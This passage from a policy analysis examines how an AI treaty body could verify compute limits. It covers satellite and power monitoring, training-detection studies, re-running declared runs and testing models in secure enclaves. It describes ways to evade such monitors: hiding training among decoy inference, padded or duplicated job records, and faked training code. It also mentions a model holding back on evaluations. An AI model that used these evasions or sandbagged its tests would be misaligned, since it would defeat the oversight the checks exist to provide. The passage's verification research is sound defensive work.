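That is a big error for a case near the limit. Suppose the 40,000 chips in the example were an estimate of this kind. If the true number was half as large, the run would have needed 97% utilization to cross the limit, which no real cluster achieves. If the true number was twice as large, 24% would have been enough.

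Converting power into computing speed adds another error. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in its directory of data centres, puts a site in Nebraska at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For late 2028 it projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. An analyst who assumed the wrong generation of chips could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly three before considering utilization.

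Thermal images are better at showing when a site was running. According to DataCentreNews UK, the British company SatVu says its satellite imagery has a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night, and that a future constellation could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. These are a vendor's claims. Even perfect images would show only that the machines were giving off heat. A chip that is waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity, so a hot building might be running at 25% utilization or 45%.

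Electricity records have the same limitation and are harder to get, since a utility usually has to cooperate and the accused state may own it. A data centre with its own generators may have no utility records at all. Where records exist, they are good evidence of dates but weaker evidence that the customer is an AI company, because other businesses also draw a large, steady load day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some using up to 500 megawatts. Smelters and paper mills can also have similar meter readings.

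The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* sensibly presents satellite imagery as one method among several. Such imagery works well for finding construction and for contradicting a government that denies a large building exists. But Epoch AI told readers of its data, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave them "in the dark about who uses it, and how much they use".

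### Evidence from inside the site

Inspectors need access to the data center to estimate utilization, the missing quantity. They could put power sensors on individual racks and look for patterns in the readings. Baker and colleagues treat this analysis as an open problem, because nobody can yet reliably predict the utilization or power readings that a known workload would produce on a known cluster. Inspectors could improve the estimate by having the operator run an agreed job on some of the chips and comparing its readings with those from the disputed period. An operator who wanted a low estimate could run the test job inefficiently, so inspectors would also need to check the code.

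Network equipment is more useful for setting an upper limit. Chips working together on a large training run constantly exchange results, which takes very fast links. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the speed of cables between server racks at about 400 gigabytes a second, and suggests replacing them with links that run at 100 megabytes a second, which is 4,000 times slower. Alternatively, simple devices attached to the cables could confirm that traffic stays below a limit. A site that only answers customers' questions could accept such limits fairly easily, because text needs very little bandwidth. The body would then not need to estimate the site's utilization, because the site could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think such limits need only physical access and minor changes to existing equipment.

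Counters on the chips would measure compute use most directly. Operators already use performance data from their chips to find faults, but it is hard to prove to a hostile government that nobody altered the figures. Baker and colleagues expect that some insecure chips might have to be replaced. An alternative is to attach a separate secure processor to each chip. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for retrofitting in less than two years, but MIRI's 2026 summary still called this a "proposed design".

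That leaves the operator's logs. They contain every part of the formula and are available now, but the accused company writes them.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Main source of error | Does it need the accused state's consent? | Usable today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and smuggling records | Upper limit on the number of chips | Unknown owners and smuggled chips | No, but chip makers must cooperate | Yes |
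| Counting on site | Number of chips | Chips moved between visits | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite images | Power capacity | Up to a factor of two, plus the type of chip | No | Yes |
| Thermal images | When the site was running | Waiting chips also give off heat | No | Yes |
| Utility records | Dates and total load | Other businesses look similar | Usually | Yes |
| Power sensors and network taps | Dates, utilization, size of a job | Nobody can yet interpret the readings reliably | Yes | Only as supporting evidence |
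| On-chip counters | Utilization | Tampering | Yes | Not against a determined state |
| Operator's logs | Everything in the formula | Omissions and false entries | Yes | Yes, if something independent confirms them |

The methods that work without consent provide information only about the building or the chips as physical objects. Methods that could establish how heavily the chips were used need access, and most also need more development. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade on-chip and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress, and they consider whistleblower programmes closest to ready. An employee who remembers the utilization figure on the control-room screen might be more useful to a fact-finding body than a year of satellite images.

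### Accounting for chip time at a declared site

If inspectors have access to the site, they can avoid the utilization problem through what researchers call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the body verifies part of it, and together they work out whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a violation.

In the example, 40,000 chips over 60 days make 2.4 million chip-days. The body picks a utilization that no operator is likely to beat, say 60%. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 1.95 million chip-days. If the operator can prove that a little over 450,000 chip-days, or 19% of the total, went to other work, too little remains for a run above the limit. The body can therefore clear the site without knowing its actual utilization. Even if the body assumed an impossible 100% utilization, the operator would only have to account for about half of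 the chip time.

Proving how a share of the chips was used is the hard part. Inspectors could rerun a random selection of the logged jobs and compare the results, but the operator won't want its code and data on a rival's machines. Inspectors would have to rerun the jobs on a small cluster that both governments trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The operator might also submit code designed to pass the check while hiding something else, and Baker and colleagues list tests for such code as work still to be done.

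The method is much better at showing that an operator complied than at proving a violation. If the operator can't account for enough of its chip time, the body knows only that a violation was possible. If the state bore the burden of proof for declared sites, that failure would be enough for a finding against it, as with India's dam.

A developer can also calculate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data. For ordinary training on text, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters used per token (a word or part of a word) times the number of tokens. Training a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. Companies keep these figures secret, and the rule leaves out much of the later training that turns a raw model into a product. The calculation is still a valuable check,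 because an operator who falsifies the chip logs must also falsify the model's records to match.

Drafters could avoid much of this by counting chip time instead of operations. The agreement might require a declaration whenever a job uses more than a fixed number of chip-days, with a published conversion rate for each type of chip. Inspectors can count chips and days far more reliably than they can estimate utilization. This rule would treat an inefficient cluster as if it were efficient, which is a little unfair to its owner, but a mistaken declaration would only mean filing one unnecessary form.

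### Finding an undeclared site

If a government has hidden an entire data centre, nobody will give the body a register. The body then has to establish that the site exists and is large enough to matter. That may be all it needs to find a breach of the duty to declare data centres. If the site is ten times the size limit, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two will not change the finding.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can detect a site as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if nobody has tried to conceal it. A site of that size needs cooling towers or big water-cooled plants, which look odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres. The cooling for a site with 1,000 chips could belong to a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

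The table adds how long each site would need to reach two possible limits, assuming 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% utilization.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^25 operations | Chance that outsiders spot an unconcealed site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | Very good |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days | 29 days | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 290 days | Poor |
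| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years | Close to none |

This is fairly reassuring for a 10^26 limit, because a single site too small to spot would take years to reach it. However, the 10-megawatt figure comes from one analysis, by Joshua Clymer, of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Searching a whole country would be harder and would also produce false alarms. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has located those that house only about 15% of the world's leading AI chips.

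The estimate also depends on the efficiency of the chips, because satellites detect cooling equipment, which indicates a site's power rather than its computing speed. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10^26 operations in about four months.

Deliberate concealment makes all of this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They think about a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, so the largest secret cluster could have roughly that many at most. That limit is too high to be reassuring, since a tenth of those chips could finish a 10^26 run in a month.

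*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle train on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that satellites would probably notice the construction. The finished site would be much harder to find. A mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be even easier to set up, because lorries and workers arriving there attract no attention. An inspectorate should probably spend more of its time on warehouses with new power lines than on the seabed.

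A developer could also spread one run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about clusters of around 5,000 chips, each small enough to escape notice. Some of their colleagues have proposed that states register every cluster above 16 H100s, which would bring in a very large number of small operators. Even that proposal did not deal adequately with networks of clusters, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies' data can probably expose a customer who splits up work to stay below a limit. This would not help against a state that owns the chips and tells the cloud company to withhold its data.

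### Whether crossing the limit matters

A body might establish accurately how much compute was used, but that fact might matter little. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. These models include some of the most capable in the world, but Anthropic's government would not have had to declare most of them under the illustrative agreement.

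The same day Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The overestimates should also worry a fact-finding body, because a government that trusted them could have accused an American company of failing to declare training runs that were too small to require declaration.

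OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. GPT-5 used less computing power in its first stage of training than its predecessor did, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Lowering the threshold would resolve this dispute but shift the problem to smaller sites. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for regulating large developers, although it expects the change to cover more of its own models than those of most competitors. The 40,000 chips in the example would exceed that threshold at 5% utilization, so it would no longer matter whether the true figure was 35% or 50%. A site with 4,000 chips would become the borderline case instead.

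But a lower limit makes hidden sites a much bigger problem. A thousand chips can reach 10^25 operations in 290 days, in a building that satellites can't pick out. The limit would also have to fall over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, so a limit meant to catch the same capability would have to drop tenfold roughly every 15 months. A limit of 10^25 would become 10^24 after 15 months, and a hundred chips in a shipping container could reach that in 290 days. This is the strongest reason to doubt that compute limits can work for long without control of the chips.

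There is also pressure to raise the threshold, because a fixed one catches more models as companies train more large ones. Epoch AI has argued that regulators will have to handle the larger number or raise the threshold. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A technical committee could revise the threshold every six months, as long as each run is judged by the one in force on the day it started. Otherwise, a state could be in breach over a run that was legal when it began.

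Another reply is to limit what models can do and use compute only to decide which ones deserve attention. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes something in between. Companies would compare their models by how well they predict text after the first stage of training, using a score called loss (lower is better). For OpenAI's models, loss has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 now. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers, so it should become outdated more slowly than a count of operations.

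Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes Pachocki's idea but points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve problems. In his comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that loss scores are also hard to compare between companies that divide text into tokens differently. A panel would therefore need an agreed test text and scoring method.

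Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models and outside auditors stationed at the companies. This combination is probably a better guide to danger than any count of operations, but it is harder to adjudicate, because a state can dispute a capability score in many more ways than it can dispute a meter reading.

A limit on total compute would be easier to apply. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict all the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, not just the size of each run. A developer would gain nothing by splitting a run into pieces, and reinforcement learning would count toward the limit. Their definition leaves out some safety research and product work, which would give companies a reason to relabel other work as exempt. They acknowledge that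 the simplest rule would count the compute used for everything an AI company does. That rule would hamper safety research, but a body could check compliance mainly by counting chips.

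## Establishing what a training run was

Suppose a body has shown that 30,000 chips ran at high load for three months. The accuser calls this a secret training run. The operator says the chips were used to answer customers' questions, or to run hundreds of experiments too small to declare. All of these would use about the same amount of electricity. To tell them apart, the body needs either physical traces of the work or records that someone else can check.

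### How training differs from inference

In a training step, the model processes a batch of data, and the software works out how each parameter contributed to the errors, then adjusts the parameters. Inference needs only the first of these stages.

| | One large training run | Inference | Many small training jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication between chips | Thousands of chips exchange results at every step | Heavy within small groups of chips, light between groups | Heavy within each job, almost none between jobs |
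| Memory | Parameters, plus the extra figures needed to adjust them | Parameters, plus the state of each conversation in progress | As for a large run, but less of it per job |
| Timing | All the chips work and pause together, about once a second | Requests start and finish at irregular times | Each job has its own rhythm |

Timing is the easiest of these to observe from outside. When the chips in a large training run stop calculating to exchange results, the power they draw falls by about 30%. They all pause together, so the whole site's power dips too, whereas a hundred separate jobs pause at different times and their dips mostly cancel out.

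### Detecting training from power and chip data

Researchers have tested several ways to detect these differences. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Rahman and Tajdari read the chips' own counters for power, temperature and memory once a second (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Kimpson first recorded the permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated the electricity meter of a whole data centre (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

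| Study | Tested on | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip, 17 models | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% of training caught, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% |
| Kimpson | One chip, one small model | All training flagged | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged |
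| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site | At least 96% of runs caught in five minutes | 27% caught in five minutes, 87% in a day |

Hiding small updates among large amounts of decoy inference was the most effective disguise against the first two methods. Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the lost accuracy by looking for the brief dip in power when the chip adjusts the parameters. The disguises they tested also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would considerably delay a developer in a race.

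The chip counters are cheap to use, but Rahman and Tajdari have to assume that the hardware is protected against the tampering described earlier. Inspectors' own probes avoid this problem, but someone would have to install and guard thousands of them.

Kimpson's method needs no examples of forbidden work, which is an advantage because nobody can anticipate every disguise. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds. Its weak point is that inspectors have to record permitted work on the operator's chips. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. Testing the monitor with a known training job would not have exposed the problem, because it still caught undisguised training. Inspectors would need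 to control what runs on the chips while they make the recording.

A meter for the whole site would be far simpler to install, and Kimpson and colleagues found that two readings a second could be enough. An operator can blur the shared rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step, but in a small experiment, the most effective version of this required 93% more compute to train an equally good model. The method has a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. A day contains 288 of these windows, so a compliant site would set off about three false alarms a day. A test that combines the whole day's windows reduces this to roughly one false alarm per thousand site-days.

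This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The site readings came from a model of a data centre, and its inference component has not been compared with real measurements. No study in the table measured a real cluster of thousands of chips. Some innocent work, such as testing an AI model on a large batch of questions, can also have a regular rhythm. For now, a suspicious power reading justifies demanding the job records but is weak support for a finding.

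### Reinforcement learning

These studies mostly used ordinary training on fixed data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task such as a maths problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts, which developers call sampling, is inference.

Sampling can take up most of the training time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which sampling took from about 70% to over 90% of each training step. In the paper's own smaller tests, it took 49% to 58%. Developers use the same software for sampling as for serving customers, and they can run sampling on separate chips. Those chips never adjust a parameter, so a detector would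 be right to classify their work as inference, but the verification body would still have to find out what the inference was for.

Even where the same chips do both the sampling and the updates, a five-second recording could easily miss an update. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of sampling for a 32-billion-parameter model takes 15 to 20 minutes.

The limits on network speed described earlier would also be less effective against reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links outside, which should prevent ordinary training across thousands of chips. In reinforcement learning, the sampling chips mainly send out text and receive new parameters after each update. The parameters of that 32-billion-parameter model occupy about 64 gigabytes, which would take 11 minutes to transfer at 100 megabytes a second,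 the slow speed suggested earlier. Each round would take half to three-quarters longer, but training could continue. For a model with a trillion parameters, the transfer would take more than five hours, so the limit would slow a frontier developer more.

Inspectors could also check how often the model's parameters change. A model that serves customers may stay unchanged for weeks, whereas the model on sampling chips changes after every round. Inspectors could ask for a cryptographic hash of the parameters in use at several random times in a day. If the hashes kept changing, the chips would probably not be serving customers. Inspectors could also check whether the model's answers left the building, since a company has to send answers to its customers.

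### Re-running a declared run

When a developer has declared a run, it can prepare evidence as the run goes along. Baker and colleagues describe checks that build on earlier research into "proof of learning". Put together, a procedure for an AI agreement could look like this:

1. Before the run, the developer gives the body hashes of its code, settings and data. It takes the starting parameters and the order of the data from a random source that it does not control.
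2. During the run, it saves regular snapshots of the model and sends the body a hash of each one promptly, so that it cannot rewrite the history later.
3. After the run, the body picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring snapshots.
4. On a secure cluster that both governments trust, inspectors load the first snapshot of each chosen segment, check it against its hash and repeat the training up to the next one.
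5. They accept the segment if their result is close enough to the developer's.

A rerun of the training will rarely match the original exactly. Computers round numbers as they work, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and AI chips often vary the order to save time. Using a different type of chip can add further differences. These errors build up over a long run, so inspectors compare short segments as well as the finished model. Developers can remove much of the variation if they plan for it. Baker and colleagues note that Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure.

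The tolerance needs to be loose enough for honest developers to pass and tight enough to catch false records. Inspectors could set it by repeating some segments they know to be genuine and measuring how much the results vary. They should also repeat a disputed segment several times, because a single re-run can fail an honest record or pass a dishonest one by chance. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), which deals with AI workflows, not training, uses the median of several re-runs for this reason.

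Random selection makes the method affordable. If a share *s* of the segments is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − s)^k

If 5% of segments are false and inspectors check 60, the chance that they miss every false segment is 0.95^60, or just under 5%. They therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, however long the run was. If only 1% are false, 60 checks give them a 45% chance, and they would need 299 checks to get back to 95%.

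Random checks will probably miss a lie in one part of a training record, just as they would probably miss a single misdeclared rack in a data centre. For example, a developer might join the records of two different runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would be false, and a random check of 60 out of 1,000 segments has a 6% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues suggest running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the parameters.

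The work involved in 60 checks depends on how often the developer saved a snapshot. The table is for an assumed run of 10^26 operations, with ten terabytes per snapshot and a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips with the speed and 40% utilization used earlier.

| Snapshots | Storage if the developer keeps them all | Share of the run that inspectors repeat | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 terabytes | 6% | 174 days |
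| 10,000 | 100,000 terabytes | 0.6% | 17 days |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 terabytes | 0.06% | Under 2 days |

Keeping only a few snapshots, as the record-keeping rules suggested earlier would allow, saves storage but makes this kind of check very slow. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that partly solves this problem. It picks segments during training, and the developer then deletes the snapshots that nobody needs, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. However, the probability formula holds only if the choices stay secret until the developer has committed to the whole run. A developer who knows that inspectors make 60 checks, and has seen them choose the 60th, can falsify everything after it.

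Nguyen and colleagues tested their system on 2,700 runs, some honest and some with altered training, mislabelled data or invented records. It worked well overall but rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, which would be an uncomfortable rate of false accusation between governments. When a cheat copied statistics from genuine training into an invented record, no statistical test they tried could distinguish that record from an honest one, and only re-running segments exposed it. This result matters to anyone who has to judge a developer's charts.

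The models in those tests had 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, so a trillion-parameter model is at least two million times larger. The full system also had the verifier train a reference model. For a frontier model, that would mean repeating the whole training run, so a treaty body would have to leave out that step.

The code written to pass a re-run, mentioned earlier, might look like training but only copy in finished parameters that someone hid in the data. Re-running it would give the declared result every time. Baker and colleagues propose checking that the code has the structure of real training and that the model has memorized the data it was most recently trained on. They warn that nobody knows which combination of checks would be enough.

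Reinforcement learning makes a training run even harder to verify. The model produces its own data during training, so the developer cannot set a random order for the data in advance. If the model looked up live web pages, inspectors would have to replay a recording of them. A matching result would show that the training was consistent with the recording, but not that the recording was genuine.

### Compute accounting and padded work

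Re-running can confirm that a declared job took place, but it cannot rule out a second, secret job on the same chips. For that, inspectors need the compute accounting described earlier, in which the operator shows that its declared jobs leave too little chip time for a violation. This gives a dishonest operator a reason to exaggerate its permitted work.

In the earlier example, a site with 2.4 million chip-days could clear itself by proving that a little over 450,000 of them went to other jobs. Suppose the operator ran one real job of 151,000 chip-days and declared it three times under different names. Each declaration would pass a re-run because the job is genuine. The site would appear to have accounted for enough chip-days, but it would still have about 2.25 million left, enough for 10^26 operations at 52% utilization.

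Baker and colleagues list three ways to inflate the accounts, with a possible answer to each:

- **Repeated jobs.** Inspectors can search for declarations that are nearly the same and require them to be rare. Honest developers also repeat jobs, for example after a hardware failure, so they would need to log the reason.
- **Padded code.** The declared program contains calculations that have no effect, and the operator skipped them. Software can look for these, but Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest trick to counter.
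- **Predictable inference.** The operator claims to have run a large model but got the same answers from something cheaper. Inspectors can demand some of the large model's intermediate results.

Another proposed check is to compare the power used in each period with the job the operator declared for it. An operator that listed one job three times would then need three stretches of matching power readings. The operator might still produce those readings with fewer chips.

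*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found, using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, that total energy use is a much weaker check. Even when inspectors know the number format of the declared work, the energy per operation can vary by a factor of two depending on the data. An operator can run the declared work with as little energy as possible and spend the rest on hidden work in a format that needs less energy per operation. In the worst case, inspectors using power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could do in the declared format. That is an upper bound, but a schedule constructed in the paper hid 41%.

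With every extra check in the analysis, including re-running the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9% of capacity. The 40,000 chips in the earlier example could do 2.05 × 10^26 operations in 60 days at full speed. If the same percentage held for them, the operator could hide about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The checks would then be enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 at this site, but not a limit of 10^25.

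The result also assumes that the declared work ran, and to check that, inspectors still need to re-run it. Neither method is ready for use between hostile governments. No suitable trusted cluster exists, and according to Baker and colleagues, showing from network traffic that a site ran only what it declared is an unsolved problem.

### What counts as one run

Even with perfect records, two governments could disagree about how many training runs took place, as with the three linked jobs described earlier. The table separates what technical staff can establish from what the agreement has to define.

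| Dispute | Question of fact | Question for the drafters |
|---|---|---|
| Several jobs in a row | Did each start from the parameters of the last? | Do linked jobs add up? |
| Several sites or companies | Did they exchange parameters or updates? | Who declares a shared run? |
| More training of an old model | Which model was it, and how much work was new? | Does the earlier work count? |
| Distillation, meaning training on another model's outputs | Which model produced the data? | Does that model's compute count? |
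| Reinforcement learning | How much work went into sampling, scoring and updates? | Which of these count? |
| Failed run | When did it stop, and did anything from it survive? | Does abandoned work count? |

The facts are easiest to establish when jobs run one after another. If the hash of the last snapshot from one job matches that of the first snapshot in the next, the jobs are linked. When a developer splits a run between two cloud companies, neither company sees all of it, so the body needs the power to combine their records. If the companies are in different countries, each government might say that the other should have declared the run, so the simplest rule is to require both to declare it.

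The obvious rule for continued training is to count all the compute used on a model since its first training run. That would stop a developer from evading the limit by training to 9 × 10^25 operations, pausing for a week and starting a "new" run. But it would also cover a hospital that spends an afternoon adapting a model someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Drafters could exempt additions below a fixed amount, perhaps 1% of the limit, as long as repeated small additions by the same developer count together. They would also need a rule for models from outside the agreement, whose original compute may be unknown.

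Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is hard to account for because the results can depend on a large amount of compute missing from the new model's logs. A developer might train a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations on answers from a large one that took 2 × 10^26. Adding the two totals treats the small model as if it were as capable as the large one, which it may not be. Ignoring the large model lets the developer pass on some of its abilities without a declaration. The link between the models is also difficult to prove because the developer can rewrite the answers. A more practical rule might require developers to name any model that supplied a substantial part of the training data, without adding its compute to the total.

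In reinforcement learning, whether a run exceeded a compute limit can depend on which operations count. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the compute into sampling, scoring and updates. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer trains once on every token it samples, and scoring takes almost no compute, sampling accounts for a quarter of the operations. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would then exceed the limit if sampling counts, but would total 9 × 10^25 and stay under it if sampling does not. Developers often discard many of the samples, and if they train on only one token in four, sampling rises to 57% of the operations.

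Sampling during reinforcement learning usually takes a larger share of the time than of the operations, because the chips spend much of the sampling time waiting for data from memory. A rule that counts chip-days, as suggested earlier, would therefore give reinforcement learning more weight than a rule that counts operations. That may be good, since much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, but the drafters should choose it deliberately.

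The illustrative agreement requires a declaration before a run starts, when nobody knows its final size. A developer may plan for 8 × 10^25 operations and continue past the limit because the model is still improving, or plan for 2 × 10^26 and abandon the failed run after a week. The agreement could require developers to declare any run planned above the limit, and to pause any other run that reaches the limit until they have declared it. Planning documents and job settings would show what the developer intended, though the developer could write them with an inspection in mind.

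Large runs also crash, and developers often go back to an earlier snapshot and repeat several days of work. A compute total taken from chip records includes the repeated work, but one calculated from the finished model's size and training data does not. If the agreement does not specify which total applies, each side can honestly report a figure that supports its case.

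## Establishing what an evaluation showed

Even with complete training records, a body could not tell what the finished model can do. The illustrative agreement addresses this with its third duty, which requires a state to run agreed evaluations and report the results truthfully. Suppose the agreement also requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete 70% of hacking tasks of a certain kind. A state reports that its new model scored below that limit, and a rival state doesn't believe it.

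The claim that the model passed combines four facts, and each can be false while the others are true.

| Fact | How it could be false | Best available check |
|---|---|---|
| This model took the test | The developer tested a weaker one | Compare hashes of the parameters |
| The testers ran this test | They changed the questions or took away tools | Secure hardware that signs a record of the software it ran |
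| The model got this score | Someone altered the score, or picked one of several | Signed results and a log of every attempt |
| The score reflects what the model can do | The testers used poor prompts, or the model held back | Repeated testing by skilled people from outside the company |

Existing technology can come fairly close to proving everything in the table except the last row. Scher and Thiergart describe securing a test as a set of narrow technical problems, and making a test measure the right thing as a long scientific effort.

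### Proving which model took which test

A developer can hash the parameters at the end of training and again at the start of the test. If the two hashes match, the parameters are identical. MIRI points out that this check could catch a developer that swaps in a weaker model for the test. The body can also compare the hash with the last one the developer committed to during training.

Requiring the hashes to match exactly is sometimes too strict. Developers often compress a model by storing each parameter with fewer digits, and the compressed version behaves much like the original but has a different hash. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address this by having secure hardware compress the model and sign a statement that links the two hashes.

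The test questions have to stay secret too. A model that has seen them in training can score well above its real ability. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs that about half of 31 models had seen test questions in training. Under a limit on dangerous abilities, a developer has an incentive to get a low score, and if it knew the questions it could train its model to fail them.

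So the evaluator wants to hide the questions from the developer, and the developer wants to hide the parameters from the evaluator. A secure enclave lets them do both. It is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read what is inside. A test in an enclave goes roughly like this:

1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signature.
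2. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software it loads and signs the list.
3. The developer and the evaluator each compare the signed hashes with those of software they have inspected. They also send a random number that has to appear in the reply, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends in the encrypted parameters and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
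5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results, and shuts down.

The signed list, called the attestation, shows which software ran, but someone still has to read that software and judge whether it can be trusted. This is difficult when the developer's code for running the model is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave.

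The body may also need to confirm that the model used by the public, or by an army, is the one that was tested. If the deployed model runs in an enclave too, inspectors can compare its hash with the tested model's. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already sells a service with a public attestation policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software running it and its standing instructions. The instructions matter because a model with the same parameters can behave very differently under different instructions.

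Where no such service exists, evaluators can repeat the test on the public version and check whether the scores are similar. This is much weaker evidence, since two different models can get similar scores. Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and even an honest change means the hashes no longer match. Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-proof version records that would show how far the released model differs from the tested one, though nobody has made such records secure enough for use between rival states.

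### The prototypes and what they cost

Three trials show how developed the method is. In the first, in 2024, the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software.

| | 2024 trial | *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | *Double Blind Evals*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, an old public model | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, also public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose parameters Google keeps secret |
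| Test | Five rows of a biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public tests | Secret prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards |
| Were both the model and the test secret? | No | No | Yes |

The 2025 prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an AI chip with no enclave, and the prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202. Enclaves on AI chips add far less overhead. Trask and colleagues cite a figure of under 5% extra computing, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

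Their trial used a single Nvidia H100. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, Nvidia's enclaves worked on only one chip at a time, which would have ruled out the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) examines a newer generation that also encrypts the links between chips, so an enclave can cover several chips at once. A test of a trillion-parameter model across many machines has yet to be done.

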